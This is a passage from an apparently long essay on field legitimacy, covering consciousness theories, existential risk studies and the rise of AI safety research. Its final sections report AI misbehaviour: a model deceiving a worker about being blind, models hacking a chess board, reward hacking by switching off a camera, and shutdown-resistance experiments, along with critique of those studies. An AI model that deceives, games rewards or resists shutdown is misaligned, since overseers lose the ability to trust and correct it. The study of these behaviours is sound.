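*Nature* asked the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau to review the paper. Lau wrote in July that it was hard to argue that the project tested the theories "in a meaningful way", and he posted his review online in August, according to Zimmer (2025) in The New York Times. In September, Lau and others published an open letter, signed by 124 researchers, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that journalists had presented it as a leading theory that had passed a serious test. They would drop the label only if "the theory as a whole" were testable, and not only "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share,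 according to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*.

The signatories were doing boundary-work inside their own field, and their target was not a fringe group. Nearly half of the people who answered a survey at the field's main conference had called the theory definitely or probably promising, Nautilus reported. Lau had professional reasons to object, since he has a theory of his own. He also knew the project well, having attended three of Templeton's six workshops, including the one in Seattle.

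Chalmers compared the pseudoscience label to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute", in a post that ScienceAlert reprinted. Erik Hoel, who has worked on integrated information theory, warned in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* of a "consciousness winter" if opponents of consciousness research seized on the letter. According to The Conversation's *Consciousness*, both sides feared that the field would be discredited, the signatories by a pseudoscientific theory and their critics by an unsupported accusation.

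The dispute reached *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, when the letter's supporters set out their case in more detail. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) replied that their theory rests on decades of conceptual, mathematical and empirical work. They said the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant view, computational functionalism, which holds that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. That view also matters for whether AI systems could be conscious. Gomez-Marin and Seth assessed the charge critically and tried to draw lessons for the field.

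The signatories were right that the experiment left the core of integrated information theory mostly untouched. But Ferrante and colleagues say much the same about the workspace theory, which the signatories did not call pseudoscience. The label is also a poor description of integrated information theory because its supporters agreed in advance on what would count against it, then co-authored a paper reporting that one of its main predictions had failed. It would be fairer to call the theory unproven, with some claims that nobody can yet test.

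Another Templeton project comes closer to testing core claims. The University of Amsterdam's *Grant pits major theories of consciousness against each other* (2022) describes a project testing integrated information theory against two theories that treat perception as the brain's prediction of its surroundings. One experiment tests whether neurons that are not firing still contribute to experience. Integrated information theory implies that they do, because a neuron that could have fired is part of what the system can do, while the other two imply that they do not. Other laboratories were to repeat each experiment at the same time.

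### Did anyone change their mind?

Tononi and Dehaene had each agreed to admit being wrong, at least to some extent, if the results went against them, but neither gave up his theory. Lau told Zimmer that the challenges did not seem to have "done anything to the theories". Seth had doubted from the start that the contest could deliver what it promised, because he thought integrated information theory was too philosophical to test directly. In 2025 he called the result a tremendous piece of work, and said the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

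*Nature* printed the rival camps' interpretations alongside the results. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that workspace theorists have also published a separate interpretation of the data, but argues that measurement is the bigger problem. For example, several theories make the same prediction about the prefrontal cortex, so one recording can count against all of them without showing which of the remaining theories is right.

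The consortium released its fMRI, MEG and electrode data for anyone to analyse. Detailed guides to the fMRI and MEG data followed in May 2026; *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* covers the MEG data. Ferrante and colleagues also called for a formal way to weigh results from different methods, and *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026) proposes a new version of a scoring index for tests between rival theories.

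*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), published in February, sets out the programme's plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. The human experiment had no single-neuron recordings, which researchers can make much more widely in animals than in people.

Some people in the field have drawn a harsher conclusion. Melvyn Goodale, a past president of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, and Adrian Owen, its president-elect, argued in the journal *Neuron* in October 2026 that grand theories of consciousness have not proved their worth. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that their working title was ruder. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), two members of the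 consortium, Pitts and Francis Fallon, blame the field's "current impasse" on the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. If they are right, both theories may address a badly posed question.

### Whose questions?

Some scientists distrust money from the Templeton charities because of their interest in religion. The physicist Sean Carroll has publicly refused funding from the sister organisation, the John Templeton Foundation, because he thinks it blurs the line between science and religion. A theory that treats consciousness as a basic feature of many physical systems might appeal more to such a donor than one that treats it as a way of handling information.

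The list of workshops partly supports this suspicion. Integrated information theory featured in four of the six, twice as many as the workspace theory, and Koch, who supports it, hosted two of them. But it was also one of the field's most prominent theories. A fifth workshop compared theories that attribute consciousness to the brain's monitoring of its own states, and another compared these with theories that don't involve such monitoring. Neither group of theories has obvious religious appeal. The foundation's January 2020 workshop included the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, who think consciousness depends on quantum effects inside cells. The workshop produced no suitable experiment.

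The funded experiment shows little sign of favouritism, since the supposedly favoured theory failed publicly. The donor's influence is easier to see in the choice of questions. The Templeton World Charity Foundation hoped to reduce the number of theories and "increase the legitimacy" of those that remained, so it paid for contests between grand theories. Goodale and Owen would probably have spent the money on something else. The foundation's *Adversarial Collaboration Drives Breakthroughs in Understanding Human Consciousness* also called the 2023 results "groundbreaking", although the scientists had declined to name a winner. Coverage of that kind helped provoke the open letter.

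The foundation has taken some steps that could reduce the field's reliance on it. It paid for a project, described in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Aligning Consciousness Research with US Funding Mechanisms*, to help consciousness researchers fit their work to American federal grants. It is also funding a study of the collaborations, in which the team will interview researchers who argued about the results but took no part in the experiments.

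## How far has existential risk studies been accepted?

Existential risk studies is the academic study of how humanity could die out or permanently collapse, and what might prevent it. The field relied on private donors from its first years, whereas consciousness researchers already had university posts when the Templeton World Charity Foundation offered them money. By 2026, the United Nations and the British and American governments were using its vocabulary, and respected journals had published its papers. But two of its best-known institutes, both at the University of Oxford, had closed, and researchers in the field disagreed about whether its methods were sound.

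### A paper and a donor

Scientists had warned about human extinction long before anyone thought of it as a field. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in the popular American magazine Parade that smoke from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to threaten the human species. Like Drexler, he went to the public before publishing the technical work. But his team's paper appeared in *Science* soon afterwards, while Drexler's detailed calculations came years after his popular book, and Sagan already had a high reputation as a planetary scientist.

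*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the field from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because he treated all such dangers as a single subject. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore also covers risks that would leave people alive but unable to develop much further.

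In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute for three years. Sandberg (2024) recalls in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record and a clear discipline, and that the institute began with none of these. At first it had three paid researchers besides Bostrom. They took European Union money for a project on the ethics of human enhancement and wrote papers on subjects they thought less important, partly for the money and partly to look like other academics. In 2008 they held a conference on global catastrophic risks and published a book of the same name, which brought together people who had worked separately on asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

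Until 2016 the institute's main funders gave it about £4.4 million in all. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of AI far more capable than people, made raising money much easier. In 2018 Open Philanthropy alone granted £13.3 million, the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff. Meanwhile, others founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012), the Future of Life Institute (2014) and, also at Oxford, the Global Priorities Institute (2018).

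### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three overlapping waves, and many researchers have worked in more than one. Their account is not neutral, because both wrote as participants and Torres had become a severe critic of the earlier waves.

The first wave grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Bostrom combined it with total utilitarianism, which says that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so that creating more happy people is a gain. He supposed that our part of the universe contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people:

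10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ people per century.

One view in existential risk studies is that the worst thing about extinction is the loss of all future lives. Beard and Torres expect most people, including academics, to find a field with aims based on this view absurd.

Some first-wave arguments were also hard for outsiders to accept. In the "doomsday argument", which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length, a person reasons as if picked at random from everyone who will ever live. Say 100 billion people have lived so far. If 200 billion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two. If 100 trillion will, it is one in 1,000. Being among the first 100 billion therefore favours the smaller total by 500 to 1. The argument produces a forecast without evidence about any particular danger. According to Beard and Torres, people in the field widely accept such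 reasoning, but outsiders are generally sceptical.

Effective altruists led the second wave, from about 2009. Many of them hold that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do, a view called longtermism. They compare projects by expected value, which is the value of each outcome times its probability, added up. One estimate puts the number of future people at 10¹⁶ even if humanity never leaves Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save, on average,

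10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives,

which is more than the number of people alive today. Sceptics of longtermism can read this result as a reason to distrust the method, since it lets a guess about the remote future outweigh almost any present need. The movement also brought most of the field's new money and many of its recruits. By about 2020 a large share of the field's scholars, perhaps most of them, were effective altruists with longtermist views.

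Researchers in the third wave borrow from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Earlier work mostly started from one danger, such as an asteroid, and traced its effects. Third-wave researchers also ask why a society would fail to cope. In a huge volcanic eruption, for example, the eruption is the hazard, dependence on ordinary farming is the vulnerability, and the exposure comes through the worldwide loss of sunlight. A society that could grow food without much sun would survive the same eruption. The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann has criticised the field for favouring "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological, over slow ones such as soil loss.

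The third wave is more accessible to outsiders because it uses their concepts and requires no opinion on how many people should live in the distant future. But its researchers define their subject less precisely, and it is harder to distinguish existential risk studies from ordinary research on disasters.

### Counting the papers

The best measurement of the field is *The state of global catastrophic risk research* by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025). They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437. A global catastrophic risk is usually one that could kill a large fraction of humanity without necessarily ending it. They then used software to group the documents by how many references they shared.

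Ten groups dealt with the subject, covering the field's foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and new biotechnology. Publications grew from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or roughly 23% a year. AI accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications.

Jehn and colleagues based their review on 1,105 documents, about a third of those they found. The full count overstates the size of the field, because people also write of the "existential risk" to a patient or an industry, and many papers mention the term only in passing. Roughly half of the documents found shared almost no references with the main body of work.

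In other ways, the count is too low. A search for two phrases misses research that uses neither, including most work on nuclear winter, which is older than the field. It even misses a paper by Jehn and others on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war. Much technical work on AI safety appears only on internet forums, which the catalogue does not cover.

Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60% of the publications. About three-quarters of all authors are men, including the ten most prolific. Small groups wrote most of the papers on the field's foundations and on food security. The two most prolific authors are Seth Baum, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and David Denkenberger of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

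Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field is "firmly established", but they are insiders. Jehn works for Denkenberger's charity, several of the others belong to the Cambridge centre, and Open Philanthropy paid for the study. Their data support a more modest conclusion, since people who share references have read the same things but may not include outsiders who accept the work. The climate papers, for example, are mostly by existential risk researchers writing about climate change, and less often by climate scientists writing about global catastrophe.

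Existential risk studies has no journal of its own. Jehn and colleagues suggest starting one, though they also see a case for publishing in other fields' journals to build connections. That second option seems better for winning scientific legitimacy, since parapsychologists had their own journal and ended up judging mainly one another's work.

### Two closures at Oxford

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising. Much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent. The institute's largest team, which worked on how governments and companies should manage AI, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

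Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute for most of its life, blames its closure on "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff invented a unit of paperwork called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant paid into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also faults the institute for putting too little effort into university politics, badly misjudging several times how the rest of the university would take its messages, and keeping an informal structure for too long as it grew.

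*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's article in Asterisk, a magazine that receives money from the institute's biggest donor, includes harsher criticism from former colleagues. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to run the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty objected to staff using Gmail and travelling without risk assessments, and it had to pay the charges on a guest's phone card that nobody had cancelled. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought that philosophers wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute wanted ideas that could improve the world.

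Sandberg's account of the final years omits a scandal. In January 2023, after Torres had found a 1996 email in which Bostrom called black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur, Bostrom published the email with an apology. The university suspended him, then concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email was published, so the email cannot have caused it. The collapse in late 2022 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had promised large sums to longtermist causes, also came too late to be the cause. Both may have made the institute harder to save.

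Oxford has never published its reason for closing the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email played no part. The university has not contradicted him, but its statement to Ough mentions only a regular review of how it organises research. In the student newspaper Cherwell's report, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the decision difficult and praised the institute's "important contribution". The accusation in that headline came from Torres, and no official statement connects it with the closure. The public evidence suggests that a long administrative dispute led to the closure, and Oxford never said that the institute's research was bad.

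The Global Priorities Institute worked much more like a normal academic department. It studied how to do the most good, and its philosophers and economists published in journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*. According to its *History of GPI*, it held 20 academic workshops, and young economists from its training programme went on to Berkeley, Chicago and MIT, among others. Ough cites the institute as proof that a similar body could survive under the same faculty. Despite its academic respectability, it closed at the end of July 2025, and *History of GPI* gives no reason.

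Jehn and colleagues name four organisations as home to many of the most prolific authors. When the Future of Humanity Institute closed, the Cambridge centre became the only one of the four inside a university, and the field's main academic base moved from Oxford to Cambridge. The other two, Baum's institute and Denkenberger's charity, are independent. Some of the work continues in Oxford under other names. Toby Ord, formerly a senior philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, now studies AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift also created. Sandberg has joined the Mimir Center, a new centre for long-term futures research.

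### A dispute over values

The best-known criticism of the field's methods came from two of its own researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at the Cambridge centre. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the field's most influential work rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, views that few people share. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

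In his popular book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord avoids part of this problem by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without saying what that potential is. He wants humanity to reach safety before deciding what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to an undefined potential. They propose studying the causes of global catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of the far future. They also want the public to have a say in which risks are worth taking.

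Defenders answer part of this criticism well by pointing out that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, whatever their moral theory. Jehn and colleagues report Baum's finding that most measures against global catastrophes are justified by their near-term benefits alone. This answer works well for pandemics and asteroids, but less well for the claim that extinction matters vastly more than other disasters, which depends on some of the disputed ethics. Some effective altruists also objected that letting a majority choose what to fund would rule out neglected causes, which are neglected because most people do not care about them.

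Another challenge came from David Thorstad, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, whose paper "High Risk, Low Reward" appears in the Global Priorities Institute's list of publications. In the simplest version of his argument, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

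If people remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, the value rises to v/r. The gain is

v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v,

or one century's worth of value, however large the risk. People who think the danger is high therefore cannot simply multiply by trillions of future lives, because later dangers would probably prevent most of those lives.

The result depends on the risk staying the same. Ord thinks humanity can reach lasting "existential security", after which the risk would be very low. If so, surviving this century is worth enormously more. Nobody can yet test which assumption is right.

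### Numbers for things that have never happened

Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with AI as the largest contributor. Newspapers have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although Ord's estimate also includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny. In 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that civilisation had perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres consider his figure of little scientific value.

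Some numbers have a firmer basis. Ord and two colleagues used fossil evidence to limit the risk of extinction from natural causes. A simple version starts from the fact that our species has lasted about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of ending it in each century, the chance of getting this far would be

0.99³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001.

If the natural risk of human extinction were one in 1,000 per century, humanity would have had only about a 5% chance of surviving this long, so the natural risk is probably lower. But only the descendants of survivors can make this calculation, so past luck may make the world look safer than it is. The institute's researchers also wrote about this bias.

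The same method cannot be used to estimate the risks from AI or engineered diseases, because people have lived with them for so short a time. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord's figure for AI relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers, who are experts in building such systems, not in forecasting their effects on civilisation. They also doubt that anyone can predict which catastrophes humanity would recover from, when economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead.

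Defenders of estimates of existential risk rely on the Bayesian view of probability, in which a probability is a degree of belief that anyone can give, however thin the evidence. A stated number is at least open to correction, and a government that has to divide money between pandemics and asteroids needs some comparison. These reasons justify making rough estimates, but the estimates are not measurements, and a figure such as one in six can look more exact than it is. Climate modellers earned trust for their numbers by comparing old projections with later temperatures. Forecasters of extinction can test their accuracy only on smaller events, such as epidemics and accidents, and success with those may not carry over.

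Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, compared how researchers had estimated existential risk probabilities and suggested how to improve the estimates, partly by ranking the methods. According to Jehn and colleagues, Beard and others later found some methods clearly better than the rest and criticised the field for often relying on the flawed ones.

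Early critics of the field faced repercussions. In a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that some colleagues feared it would cost their institutes funding. Yet critics were not excluded from the field. The 2024 anthology containing Beard and Torres's history reprints the paper as its second chapter, Kemp co-wrote the review by Jehn and colleagues, and Thorstad published his objections while employed by an institute regarded as part of the field.

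### Governments and the United Nations

Politicians took up the subject faster than most academic disciplines did. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on future technologies in 2015, and several of his colleagues gave evidence to the British parliament. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted him in a speech to the General Assembly in 2021. The UN went beyond speeches in the Pact for the Future, which came out of a 2024 summit and explicitly mentions existential risks. However, Jehn and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the pact's plans in this area had not yet led to action.

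In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act led the research organisation RAND to publish a 2024 assessment of the risks from AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND could study these dangers without deciding how much unborn people matter, which is close to the separation Cremer and Kemp had asked for.

The older fields still have more influence over what governments worry about. One study of the UN's digital library found that 69% of its references to threats to human existence concerned nuclear war, which has no group of its own among the ten that Jehn and colleagues identified. Many countries leave global catastrophes out of their national risk assessments, perhaps partly because officials use charts that can place a disaster that kills thousands close to one that kills billions.

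## How did AI safety research move into the mainstream?

AI safety research started among the same people and donors as existential risk studies, but it has moved much further into mainstream science and government. Until about 2014, one small institute outside any university and a few philosophers at Oxford did most of the research. By 2026, it was a popular subject in computer science departments, the biggest AI companies did their own safety research, and several governments had institutes that tested AI systems.

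### One small institute

Concern about advanced AI predates the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines, and so leave human intelligence far behind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes most thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build a machine cleverer than any person. According to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff), its staff turned to the dangers of such a machine in 2005, after realising that it might wipe people out.

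MIRI's researchers, and Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, mostly imagined future AI as an ideal decision-maker that always picks the action with the highest expected value. One of their results is about an AI whose designers give it a fixed value for letting people switch it off. If the value is too low, the AI resists. If it is too high, the AI tries to provoke people into pressing the switch. If the designers make the AI indifferent, it takes extreme risks, because failing is no worse for it than being switched off.

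Arguments like this gave outsiders nothing to measure, and no AI of the time resembled the ones they described. Most academics thought the subject "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Campos and Schiff write that only a minority of the people at MIRI and Bostrom's institute had a background in technical AI research.

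Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Some of the people building advanced AI therefore knew the arguments about its dangers from early on.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

Around 2012, researchers found that neural networks, which learn from examples, became far more capable with more layers and computing power. Two years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought concerns about AI to a wide audience. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped pay for it.

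According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), three of the 11 members of the scientific committee were founders of DeepMind. The others included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and the president of the field's main international conference. Yudkowsky and Bostrom spoke alongside AI developers in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from repeating what others had said without permission. They created conditions close to those that Frickel and Gross describe, by involving high-status scholars and allowing several days to win people over.

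Afterwards the participants published an open letter and a list of research priorities. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) lists Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among the signatories, along with academics from Harvard, Stanford and Oxford and employees of Google, Microsoft and IBM. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. Drexler, by contrast, had published his popular book before most chemists had seen any technical case for his machines.

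Over the next two years, the field gained money and university posts. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates OpenAI and a new Cambridge centre for the future of intelligence to 2015, and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to 2016. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus that year and gave Russell's centre $5.6 million for its first two years.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

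In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems that anyone in machine learning could work on. Two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had been in Puerto Rico. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harm that a designer did not intend, and illustrated them with a robot that cleans offices:

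- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but not phones, and nobody has time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out new ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Unfamiliar settings.** It learned to clean in an office and then goes to work in a factory.

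Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" of superintelligent machines to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to vague speculation. They also cited years of ordinary machine-learning research on related problems. A graduate student could now work on AI safety without holding any opinion about human extinction. Hambrick and Chen's model of new fields would predict that this framing helps, because it made AI safety look like an extension of established researchers' existing work.

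People could accept the field's research problems and still reject the reason the field existed. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* quotes a researcher who recently said that he did alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff". Alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the values of its makers or users, is a central part of AI safety. The remark is an example of boundary-work, because he was separating himself from a field in which outsiders would probably place him.

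### Learning from human judgement

The field's biggest success with engineers came from the problem of oversight. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and others published a method for training an AI system on people's preferences. People look at pairs of answers, A and B, and say which is better. A second model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the scores predict the choices:

chance that people prefer A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

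If A scores one point more than B, for example, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Engineers then train the main system to produce answers with high scores. People need to judge only a sample of answers, because the scoring model estimates their preferences for the rest.

Companies adopted the method because it made chatbots more helpful and less rude. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, released in November 2022. The method has since become so common that few people think of it as safety research. Physiologists took some of Gall's ideas and left the phrenologists out, and something similar happened to Drexler and the word "nanotechnology". AI safety researchers fared better, because the companies that adopted their method also hired them.

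### Counting papers, events and money

In 2026, one researcher compiled a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, from 2005 to June 2026. The researcher also counted papers by searching a large preprint archive for phrases typical of the field.

| Year | AI safety papers | Papers on training from human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 1,010 |
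| 2025 | 3,813 | 1,777 |

Some of this growth comes from a change in vocabulary, since a phrase search misses older work that used other words for the same thing. But a tenfold rise in four years is hard to explain by vocabulary alone.

The share of events about philosophy and strategy fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical research rose to about 60%. The compiler warns that these figures partly reflect how the records were collected, with recent years covered in much more detail. The 67% figure is especially uncertain because it represents six of only nine events the compiler found before 2014. The direction of the change is still believable, and it agrees with Burden et al., who describe a turn from theory to experiments after 2014.

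The compiler's list of grants with a known amount and recipient totals about $764 million, with about $415 million from philanthropists, $339 million from governments and $9 million from companies. Philanthropists have therefore given more overall, though the compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 may be true of new money each year. Some of the government figures are also announced budgets, which may not all have been spent. The list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may be why research on the inner workings of AI models looks so cheap, with only about $1 million in listed grants but 657 papers in 2025.

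The British government supplied the largest share of the public money. In November 2023 it hosted an international summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park, and it has tested the most advanced models since then, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, and Christiano became head of safety at the American one. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names, renaming them the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

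### A closed circle

As the field gained influence, critics complained that its members mostly talked to one another. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community works for a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Princeton CITP, a university technology policy centre where several of them worked, they examined four areas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, and later write papers that its forums discuss and its donors fund. Because members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas keep reaching people who make decisions.

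The study explains how a belief can spread, but true beliefs can spread the same way. Ahmed and colleagues' editors also did not regard mainstream computer science as a neutral judge. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, they argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what can be published in the field.

Insiders make similar complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Eight of them thought the field too insular, and nine thought it relied too heavily on theoretical arguments such as Bostrom's. The interviewer chose people partly for their differing opinions and could not get anyone from MIRI, so the counts are weak evidence of how common these views are. Transformer, whose main funder is also the field's largest donor, also criticized the field as insular,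 describing researchers who live together, date one another and publish on LessWrong, a web forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. When Krueger asked researchers in the field why they avoided academic venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Peer review is thin in places. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on alignment. Nine discussed their own limits, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Ten papers are very few. With none out of ten, the usual 95% upper bound is

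1.96² / (10 + 1.96²) ≈ 28%,

so as many as a quarter of all alignment papers could have such a check. Navaie was also the only person who coded the papers, and uses the result to argue for a new code of research practice.

In a larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 of them, or nearly 3%, as purely about safety. These papers went through the same peer review as everything else at those conferences, so AI safety researchers no longer publish only on their own forums.

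The same study found a gap between AI safety and AI ethics, whose researchers work on present harms such as biased decisions. Some ethics researchers think talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already hurting. Safety researchers often find calls for "justice" too vague to build into a system. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the two fields. But half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both, so the split is sharpest among specialists.

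### The apes that seemed to talk

The most detailed criticism came from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares attempts to teach apes language with studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its makers do not want.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost like a child and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Another researcher, Francine Patterson, reported that her gorilla Koko knew over 1,000 signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild apes.

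Terrace recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers and studied the videos. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim with the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace suggested that apes had simply learned that making many signs brought food or tickles. He published his results and funders abandoned the field.

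Summerfield and colleagues blame the problems of animal-language research on excitement, researchers who were too attached to their animals, a reliance on striking anecdotes, and the lack of any agreed test for language. They see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one often-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. In a chess study, researchers counted a model as "hacking" even when it only made an unexpected move, and they said that models "often" hacked. Summerfield and colleagues think "often" is fair for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the figure for DeepSeek R1 was only 8%.

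Summerfield and colleagues also object to the scenarios researchers give the models. In several experiments, a model is told both to finish a task no matter what and to let people shut it down. If it sometimes keeps working, that may reflect the conflicting instructions, even though it sounds like a fight for survival. A model might waver in the same way if told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better. As far as they could see, none of the main studies they discussed had yet passed peer review.

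A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that the field needed better control conditions. But he thought a single example can be useful for showing that a failure is possible, rather than how often it happens. He also defended words such as "deceive", arguing that a character can have beliefs and aims that the actor does not share, and that most people only ever meet an AI model in its role as an assistant.

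AI safety experiments are also easier to repeat than ape language experiments. Unlike the researchers who raised Washoe, anyone with access to an AI model can repeat an experiment a thousand times in an afternoon under slightly different conditions. Summerfield and colleagues praise AI safety researchers for releasing their data and code so that others can do this.

### Speed and access

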